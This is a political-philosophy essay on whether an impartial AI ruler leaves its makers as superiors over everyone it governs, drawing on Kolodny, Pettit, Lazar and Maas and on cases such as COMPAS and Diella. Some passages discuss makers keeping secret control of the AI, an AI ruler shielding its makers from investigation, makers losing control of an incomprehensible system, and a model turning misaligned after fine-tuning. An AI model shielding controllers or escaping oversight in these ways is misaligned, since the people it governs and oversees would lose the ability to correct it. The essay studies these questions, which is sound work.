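Visa decisions show why machine rule might be worth trying. According to figures from 2018 that Branford cites, Germany rejected about 22 percent of visa applicants from Africa and about 2 percent of those from North America and Australia. Application forms leave little room for personal circumstances, and refusals often just repeat the published criteria. Giving everyone a proper hearing would take an enormous number of officials. Software does not get tired, and it could apply the same criteria to everyone while using far more information about each person.

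Branford rejects this argument even for unbiased software, because relating to people as equals means recognising them as equals and responding to their claims, which AI cannot do. Branford also argues that the applicant's real relationship is with the citizens in whose name the state controls the border, and that a supposedly objective system hides them. A feudal lord who let the weather or a roll of the dice decide what happened to his serfs would still not be their equal.

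The lord's dice test Kolodny's point about lotteries. Both the dice and a draft lottery leave the outcome to chance. But citizens with equal votes can set up a draft lottery and then enter it on the same terms, whereas the lord chose the dice and has nothing at stake. Having no influence is a form of equality only if nobody else has any. Border software is more like the dice, since citizens' representatives choose it and the applicants have no vote. Because Sparks and Jayaram's conditions protect citizens, the software could meet all of them and still leave the applicants subject to the citizens' will.

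Branford's point about recognition is less convincing. It relies partly on the disputed claim that current AI only mimics understanding, and Branford admits that existing procedures already apply abstract criteria mechanically. Someone fleeing a war might prefer a correct decision from a machine to a refusal from a sympathetic officer, but they can also want a hearing from someone who understands what is at stake. Branford allows for software at borders that catches officers' mistakes, as long as officers do not simply defer to it.

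### Nobody to blame

Sparks and Jayaram have a doubt of their own, because they suspect that anyone who imagines a machine sending them to prison will feel uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just. Theories of domination and hierarchy have trouble explaining this unease because they mostly concern removing bad relationships, while the machine may also remove a good one.

Perhaps we want to be judged by people who might have been in our place. The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that when judge and judged could swap places, a community of equals imposes the judgment on itself. Their best example is a jury. Sparks and Jayaram agree that a machine could not swap places with anyone, but they doubt that the mere possibility of swapping is enough. They imagine a society that picks children at random to become rulers for life, with wide discretion over the law. Anyone could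 have been a ruler, but we would hardly call the rulers' decisions democratic.

They think a different reversal matters more, in which a citizen judged by an official can judge the official in return. In a caste system, part of what makes people at the bottom inferior is that they are not supposed to blame those at the top. A human official can also feel the citizen's blame and resentment and may decide differently because of them, which gives the citizen a little influence over the decision. People can criticise a camera, but it makes no sense to resent it. Arguing with a clerk who has no choice but to follow the rules is frustrating in a similar way, because the citizen has a complaint but nobody to blame.

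It is unclear how much this matters, and Sparks and Jayaram do not claim to know. They compare it to a marriage in which both partners have an equal say and can criticise each other's decisions, but neither ever resents or reproaches the other. Something important seems to be missing from such a marriage, although they also say that society is not like a marriage.

Pettit would probably worry less. He thinks an injustice always gives someone grounds for complaint, even when there is no offender to blame. The complaint can go to whoever can put things right, usually the state, and a search for culprits may distract people from repairing their institutions. This is persuasive for small matters. A driver wrongly fined by a camera needs an office that will cancel the fine and fix the camera, but doesn't need someone to resent.

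The argument is less persuasive for a prison sentence, where the person may want whoever is responsible to face them. The obvious candidate is the designer, but Sparks and Jayaram note that the further designers are from a decision, the more easily they can say that they could not have foreseen it. Sometimes this will be true. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and the resulting model praised Nazis. A designer who got that result by accident might honestly be surprised. At other times it will be a poor excuse, and a prisoner without access to the design records would find it hard to tell which. The designer may never even learn the defendant's name. Blaming a judge may not achieve much either, if the judge does not care what defendants think, but the judge at least has to pass sentence with the defendant in the room.

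## Whether the makers of an impartial AI ruler stand above everyone else

A prisoner sentenced by a machine may have nobody to resent, but somebody still designed the machine. Müller objects to rule by automation on the ground that the people who deploy such a system keep their power over others. Applied to an AI that governs a whole society and favours nobody in it, the objection has five premises:

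1. The AI's decisions depend on choices that could have gone otherwise.
2. Particular people made those choices.
3. In making them, those people exercised power over everyone the AI rules.
4. Such power makes its holders superior to people who have no comparable power over them in return.
5. The AI's equal treatment of the people it rules does not cancel that superiority.

Defenders of machine rule have a reasonable reply to each premise, and some of the replies force a change in the argument.

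### A standard that leaves nothing to choose

The inventor of the pocket calculator does not rule over people who add, because the inventor had no say in what seven plus five equals. If political questions had correct answers and an AI could find them, its makers might be in the same position. The political philosopher David Estlund calls rule by the wise *epistocracy*. He doubts that it is fatal to democracy, but he thinks we will understand the challenge better if we consider, for a while, that democrats may have no answer to it. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the wise ruler is an AI.

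This reply works for some choices. A sensible designer would have no real decision to make about whether murder should be a crime. But a correct standard often permits more than one answer. *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* describes a boss who has a few hours of overtime to assign and two workers with equal claims to them. A government faces the same problem when two towns have equal claims to one hospital. The makers could have the AI draw lots, but they would first have to decide which cases count as ties. On other questions, such as which kind of fairness a risk score should have, careful people still disagree, and somebody has to choose whose answer the AI will use.

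The makers of an impartial AI ruler would have power over everyone else even if only one standard were correct, because they could have installed a different one, although doing so would have been wrong. Similarly, a surgeon has power over whether her patient lives, even when she performs the right operation.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that serving justified ends is not enough to justify power. Its holders must also follow proper procedures and be the right people to hold it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, apps that warned people of contact with an infected person needed a protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The companies chose a version that protected privacy but could not help health officials with their own contact tracing. Lazar sets aside whether this was the right balance and objects that two companies made a decision that should have belonged to the public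 health authorities of democracies.

### Accidents and many hands

Thousands of people contribute to a large AI system, and training can have results that none of them wanted. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, it also praised Nazis, which nobody had decided it should do. A defender of machine rule could say that an AI ruler's policies would similarly have no author.

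In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a Delft University of Technology dissertation, Maas (2025) calls the people who develop and deploy an AI system its *shapers* and the people subject to it the *affected*. The developers include managers, programmers, whoever sets the acceptable error rates, and expert advisers such as doctors. Maas accepts that a system will have effects no shaper intended, but replies that building and using it is still a deliberate choice. This is true, but it shows only that the shapers chose to take a risk, not that they chose each result.

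Lazar's test is more useful because it depends on who controls a system, not who wrote it. Designers or deployers hold the power if they effectively control the system. But if the system has learned its own behaviour and works at a speed and scale that they cannot control, perhaps the system itself holds power.

Suppose an AI ruler gives shorter prison sentences to people who write long statements to the court, though nobody planned this. If the makers find out and can retrain the AI, the pattern continues only if they allow it to. If they find out and can do nothing about it, they have lost control, and the AI rules them as well as everyone else. The makers would then not be rulers, but this hardly makes machine rule more attractive.

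How the people involved are organised matters more than how many there are. A company has rules for making decisions, so it can decide things collectively in a way that the millions of people whose web posts end up in the training data cannot. Within the company, the people who approve each new version can change the AI, while a contractor who rated answers for two weeks had some influence over it but cannot change it now. Dividing the authority to approve versions would help a little. As Sharp notes, Kolodny thinks hierarchy comes in degrees, so each member of a board of nine would be less of a superior than a sole owner.

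The objection should therefore be about whoever can change or keep the AI's rules, who may not be the people who first chose them.

### Writing a rule and ruling

One might argue that the makers of an AI ruler do not themselves rule, because they only write rules. Similarly, the person who writes a parking regulation leaves its enforcement to a warden, who may decide to excuse a nurse.

This argument was more convincing when people had to apply the rules. Young, Bullock and Lecy describe how information technology has moved discretion from "street-level" officials, who deal with the public, to the bureaucracies that run the systems. They expect AI to speed this up. So the people who design these systems now make some of the decisions that officials used to make when they applied the rules.

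Pettit's ways of interfering with a choice include removing an option and penalizing it. Someone who makes a rule can do either to everyone in advance, but the effect depends on enforcement. If officials catch one illegal parker in four and fine each of them €200, parking illegally costs €50 on average. Software that catches everyone raises the average to €200 under the same rule. Lazar makes the same point about leased cars that shut down as soon as the driver misses a payment. Lenders used to depend on unreliable debt collection, and he thinks the greater certainty gives them more power over the driver.

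Still, people can write rules without having power over those who must follow them. A law professor who drafts a model statute has no power over a country that adopts it, because the legislature could have refused. Engineers who write what an elected assembly has ordered are in much the same position. Choosing a rule gives someone power over other people only if the rule can take effect without agreement from them or their representatives.

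Maas uses a broader account of power, taken from Cristiano Castelfranchi, in which one person has power over another who depends on them to reach a goal. A loan applicant who depends on a bank's algorithm also depends on the people who built it and put it to use, because its output depends on them. But people in a lift also depend on its engineers, who are not their superiors. For Maas, dependence amounts to domination only when the power is also uncontrolled. Maas gives three reasons why the power of the people who shape AI usually is uncontrolled: they make the important decisions, opaque systems make it hard to hold anyone accountable, and existing social structures make them difficult to challenge. All three could easily apply to a ruling AI, though a country could design its institutions to avoid some of them.

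### Power in return

MacRae argues in *Does domination require unequal power?* that domination requires an imbalance of power. Without one, he thinks, we could no longer say that domination denies people equal status or stops them from looking others in the eye. If two neighbours could each ruin the other, for example, it would be odd to say that either stood below the other. On this view, the makers of an AI ruler would not be superior to the people it ruled if those people had enough power over the makers.

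On Kolodny's account, as Sharp explains it, if a body controls how officials use their power over you, you are subordinate to that body instead of to the officials. If you also have an equal say in that body's decisions, you are less subordinate to the officials. So if citizens voted regularly on what the AI should do, and the engineers had to carry out the result, the engineers would be more like civil servants than rulers.

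Sharp points out that a million bondsmen who elect their next master are still bondsmen. He thinks Kolodny can answer this difficulty, because voting is only one of the conditions. Elections must also be regular, the office must have a justification that does not depend on who holds it, and the holder must have no more discretion than that justification requires. An engineer with a broad mandate to "improve the system" between elections would fail the last condition.

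Lazar and Maas both argue that inviting people to take part in the design is not enough if the company keeps the final decision. Maas adds that people can take part only as long as the developers want them to. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, could only advise.

### Makers who live under their own rules

The makers might also pay taxes to the AI and stand trial in its courts, so a defender of its rule could conclude that they are subjects like everyone else.

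Critics of AI often focus on the inequality between marginalised groups and other people, but Maas focuses on the inequality between the people who shape a system and everyone it affects. An impartial AI could leave this second inequality in place, which matters even to people the system treats well.

The makers of an impartial AI ruler who live under its rules are equal to other people only if they have no easier way out of those rules than other people do. Similarly, a master could treat a hundred slaves identically, and even do the same work and eat the same food, but he would not be their equal as long as he could stop whenever he liked.

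After these replies, the objection applies only to people who can change an AI ruler without the agreement of those it rules. They stand above the ruled, and having designed the AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

### Four versions of one maker

Suppose an engineer called Marta designs an AI to run a country's courts, taxes and licences, and it treats like cases alike regardless of who is involved. Whether Marta is anyone's superior depends on what happens after she designs it.

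Marta might die on the day the AI starts work, leaving nobody able to alter it. She would have made more decisions for other people than most kings, but on Kolodny's account she would be nobody's superior, just as dead legislators are not the superiors of people who inherit their laws. The citizens would still have a complaint, since they could not change the rules they live under. Lazar would say that they lacked collective self-determination. Donahue thinks any form of epistocracy gives a people too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement. Voting to abolish slavery, for example, is an achievement for a country in a way that having a machine abolish it is not. Citizens could make either complaint without having a superior. In practice, though, Marta would probably have successors, because somebody would own the files or control the electricity, and anyone able to retrain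 the AI or switch it off could take over the power she had held.

Now suppose that Marta lives on under the AI, with no special access to it. If citizens can amend its rules by voting, she has one vote and is their equal in power, though perhaps not in every respect. Her neighbours might treat the founder's opinions with undeserved reverence, which Kolodny would count as a form of superiority. She might also know better than anyone which expenses the AI lets people deduct from their taxes, though publishing the design would remove much of that advantage.

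But if Marta secretly keeps a password that lets her change any rule, then on Pettit's account she dominates the whole country, even if she never uses it and nobody finds out. By contrast, if Pettit is right that inferiority in Kolodny's sense requires the people involved to be aware of it, Marta would become everyone's superior on the day a newspaper revealed the password. It would be strange for the newspaper rather than the password to put her above everyone, so Pettit's account seems better here.

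Destroying the password might not solve the problem. Pettit quotes Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power". If people suspected that Marta had kept a copy, they would have a reason to flatter her, and she would find it very hard to prove that she hadn't.

Finally, suppose Marta trained as a surveyor. Before giving up all access to the AI, she adds a rule that nobody may sell a house without a surveyor's certificate. The rule applies to everyone, including surveyors who sell their own homes. If people sell 100,000 houses a year and each certificate costs €400, the country's 2,000 surveyors earn an extra €20,000 each. Marta has abused her position. Kolodny holds that officials must not decide for improper reasons, such as a bribe or a personal favour, even when the decision itself would have been permissible.

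But getting richer does not make Marta a ruler. She can no longer change the rule, and she has no more power over people selling houses than any other surveyor has. That power depends on whether surveyors can refuse the certificate as they please. If they can, the 2,000 surveyors have power over anyone who wants to sell a house. If they must issue it whenever a house meets a published standard, requiring it is mostly an expensive formality.

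So Marta is clearly everyone's superior only when she keeps the password. The makers of today's AI systems are mostly like the Marta who keeps it, because they can retrain their models or give them new instructions. Robert Moses is now more like the Marta who died, since other people decide what happens to his bridges.

### The seven cases compared

The real cases are less tidy, partly because several groups of makers usually share the power.

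| Case | Who chose, and why? | Does it work by itself? | Can people see the choice? | Can they contest it? | Does it bind the makers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Island bridges | Moses, probably to keep buses out | Yes, against tall vehicles | The height, but not the motive | They could lobby, but the bridges were hard to alter | Hardly; people with cars could drive under them |
| Tomato harvester | University scientists, to replace hand-picking | No; growers and canners had to adopt it | Yes | Their lawsuit failed on appeal | No; its designers did not pick tomatoes for a living |
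| COMPAS | Northpointe, mainly to predict accurately; agencies chose the norm groups | No; officials act on the score | Partly; the weights are secret | Their answers, but not the formula | Rarely |
| Smart Check | City staff, to share out wrongful investigations | No; staff investigate and decide | Yes, more than usual | Individuals could appeal; the Council could only advise | Rarely |
| Grok and other chatbots | Companies and raters, partly by accident | Yes, though readers can ignore the answers | Seldom | Hardly, though users can switch | No; the makers can change the model |
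| Claude at the Pentagon | Anthropic, over reliability and surveillance | The training does, but not the contract | Mostly; Anthropic stated its limits | The Pentagon could, but its targets could not | Partly; Claude should refuse to help Anthropic seize power |
| Diella | Edi Rama and AKSHI, officially to stop corruption | No known tender decisions | Very little | Unclear | Untested; AKSHI built it |

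In these cases, the makers hardly ever lived with the artifact on the same terms as the people it affected. Ordinary people could contest a mistake in their own case more easily than the rule behind it. The Pentagon was the main exception, because it could bargain with Anthropic and buy from someone else.

Good motives did not make the makers easier to challenge. Amsterdam's staff seem to have had the best intentions of anyone in the table, but welfare recipients had no more power to veto Smart Check than defendants had to veto COMPAS. Every tomato picker could see the harvester, but being able to see a choice did not make it much easier to challenge either.

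The cases differ most in who ended up with the power. In one it was Moses's park commission, in another the growers who bought the harvester, and in a third it was partly the officials who act on a risk score. The objection to an AI ruler is strongest where the artifact acts by itself and its makers can still change it. Of the seven cases, chatbots come closest to this, although nobody has to obey a chatbot's answer.

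### Having authority and hiding it

Critics of machine rule often claim both that the makers have authority over everyone else and that the machine hides it. These claims are separate, because authority can be exercised in the open. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, openly gives the company the final say on safety. A soft drink company, meanwhile, can keep its recipe secret without having authority over anyone. The remedies also differ, since publishing a rule ends the secrecy but leaves the rule's author in charge.

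Authority is hidden in several ways in these cases, not always deliberately. One is physical permanence, since people seldom question a bridge that has stood for decades. Another is legal secrecy, as when Northpointe withholds its formula as proprietary or AKSHI runs a tender as a state secret. A court or legislature could end that secrecy by ordering disclosure.

Technical difficulty is harder to overcome. Nobody can publish a language model's views in a form that people could check, whereas Northpointe could publish its weights. *Digital Domination* (2025) adds that the algorithms behind social media and digital advertising can influence people subconsciously, which makes it hard for them to know that they have something to complain about. Explaining a system may help, but Maas doubts that it is enough, because people also need to know who is answerable for the system and how to challenge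 them.

Describing a system as neutral can hide the authority behind it, even when every technical detail is public. Rama's remark that Diella has no cousins draws attention away from the people who would choose its criteria. Lazar makes a similar complaint about AI companies that describe their safety rules as aligning models with human values. He thinks this description is partly true, but that the companies are also using the models to govern their users. He says search engines have no "neutral" path either, because people disagree about which information matters and the engine has to rank it somehow.

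Impartiality can make the makers' power harder to find. ProPublica found the disparity in COMPAS by comparing Black and white defendants. Suppose an AI ruler took one percent of every payment for the company that built it. Every group of citizens would lose the same share, so a comparison between groups would show no bias. An investigator would have to compare the citizens with the company.

A ruling AI could still disclose its makers by listing, with every decision, who approved the rule and when. Maas calls the origin of a system, including who developed and deployed it, its *deontic provenance*, and argues that people must be able to trace it before they can contest what the makers decided. But such a label needs an independent institution behind it. Maas gives the example of Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people, which displayed security seals it had made itself and later leaked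 its users' data.

### When nobody stands outside

In most of the seven cases, somebody outside the makers' control could examine what they had done. Reporters got COMPAS scores through a public records request, Albanian prosecutors investigated AKSHI, and two American courts reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic. An AI that ruled everyone might also run the courts and the records office. A prosecutor who suspected its makers would then have to ask the AI for a search warrant. The makers would be safe as long as the AI protected their access to it, even if they left it impartial in every other case.

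People ruled by such an AI would also have fewer alternatives. Someone who could not reach Jones Beach by bus could go to another beach, and a Grok user can switch to another chatbot. The AI's subjects could at best emigrate. If it ruled the whole world, they could not even do that, and they would have no other ruler to compare it with. Researchers could find the Southern State Parkway's bridges unusually low only because there were other parkways to compare them with.

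Lazar measures power by how strongly it affects people, how much of their lives it covers and how many of them it reaches. Moses's bridges affected a few journeys, and a risk score affects a narrow set of decisions about people the police have arrested. A ruling AI could strongly affect almost every part of everyone's life. So even if Northpointe's power over defendants seems tolerable, the same kind of power over a whole society might not be.

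In another respect, the cases may exaggerate the makers' power. Moses knew that a low bridge would block a bus, but the makers of a very capable AI might not understand its decisions well enough to control them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of governance assume that rulers and the people they govern have roughly comparable cognitive abilities. Judges can review an agency's decision partly because they can follow its reasoning. If nobody could follow the AI's reasoning, an outside inspector would be of little use, and the makers might be no better able to oversee the AI than the inspector. They would then be subject to the AI like everyone else, as Sparrow fears.

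Lazar doubts that a society that handed self-government in important areas to computer models would be a society of equals. He concludes that researchers should try to prevent anyone from deploying an all-powerful AI, even one that is reliably aligned with human interests. His argument is weaker against an AI that an elected assembly could correct or switch off, because citizens would keep some control, at least if the assembly could understand what it was voting on without relying on the AI's makers.
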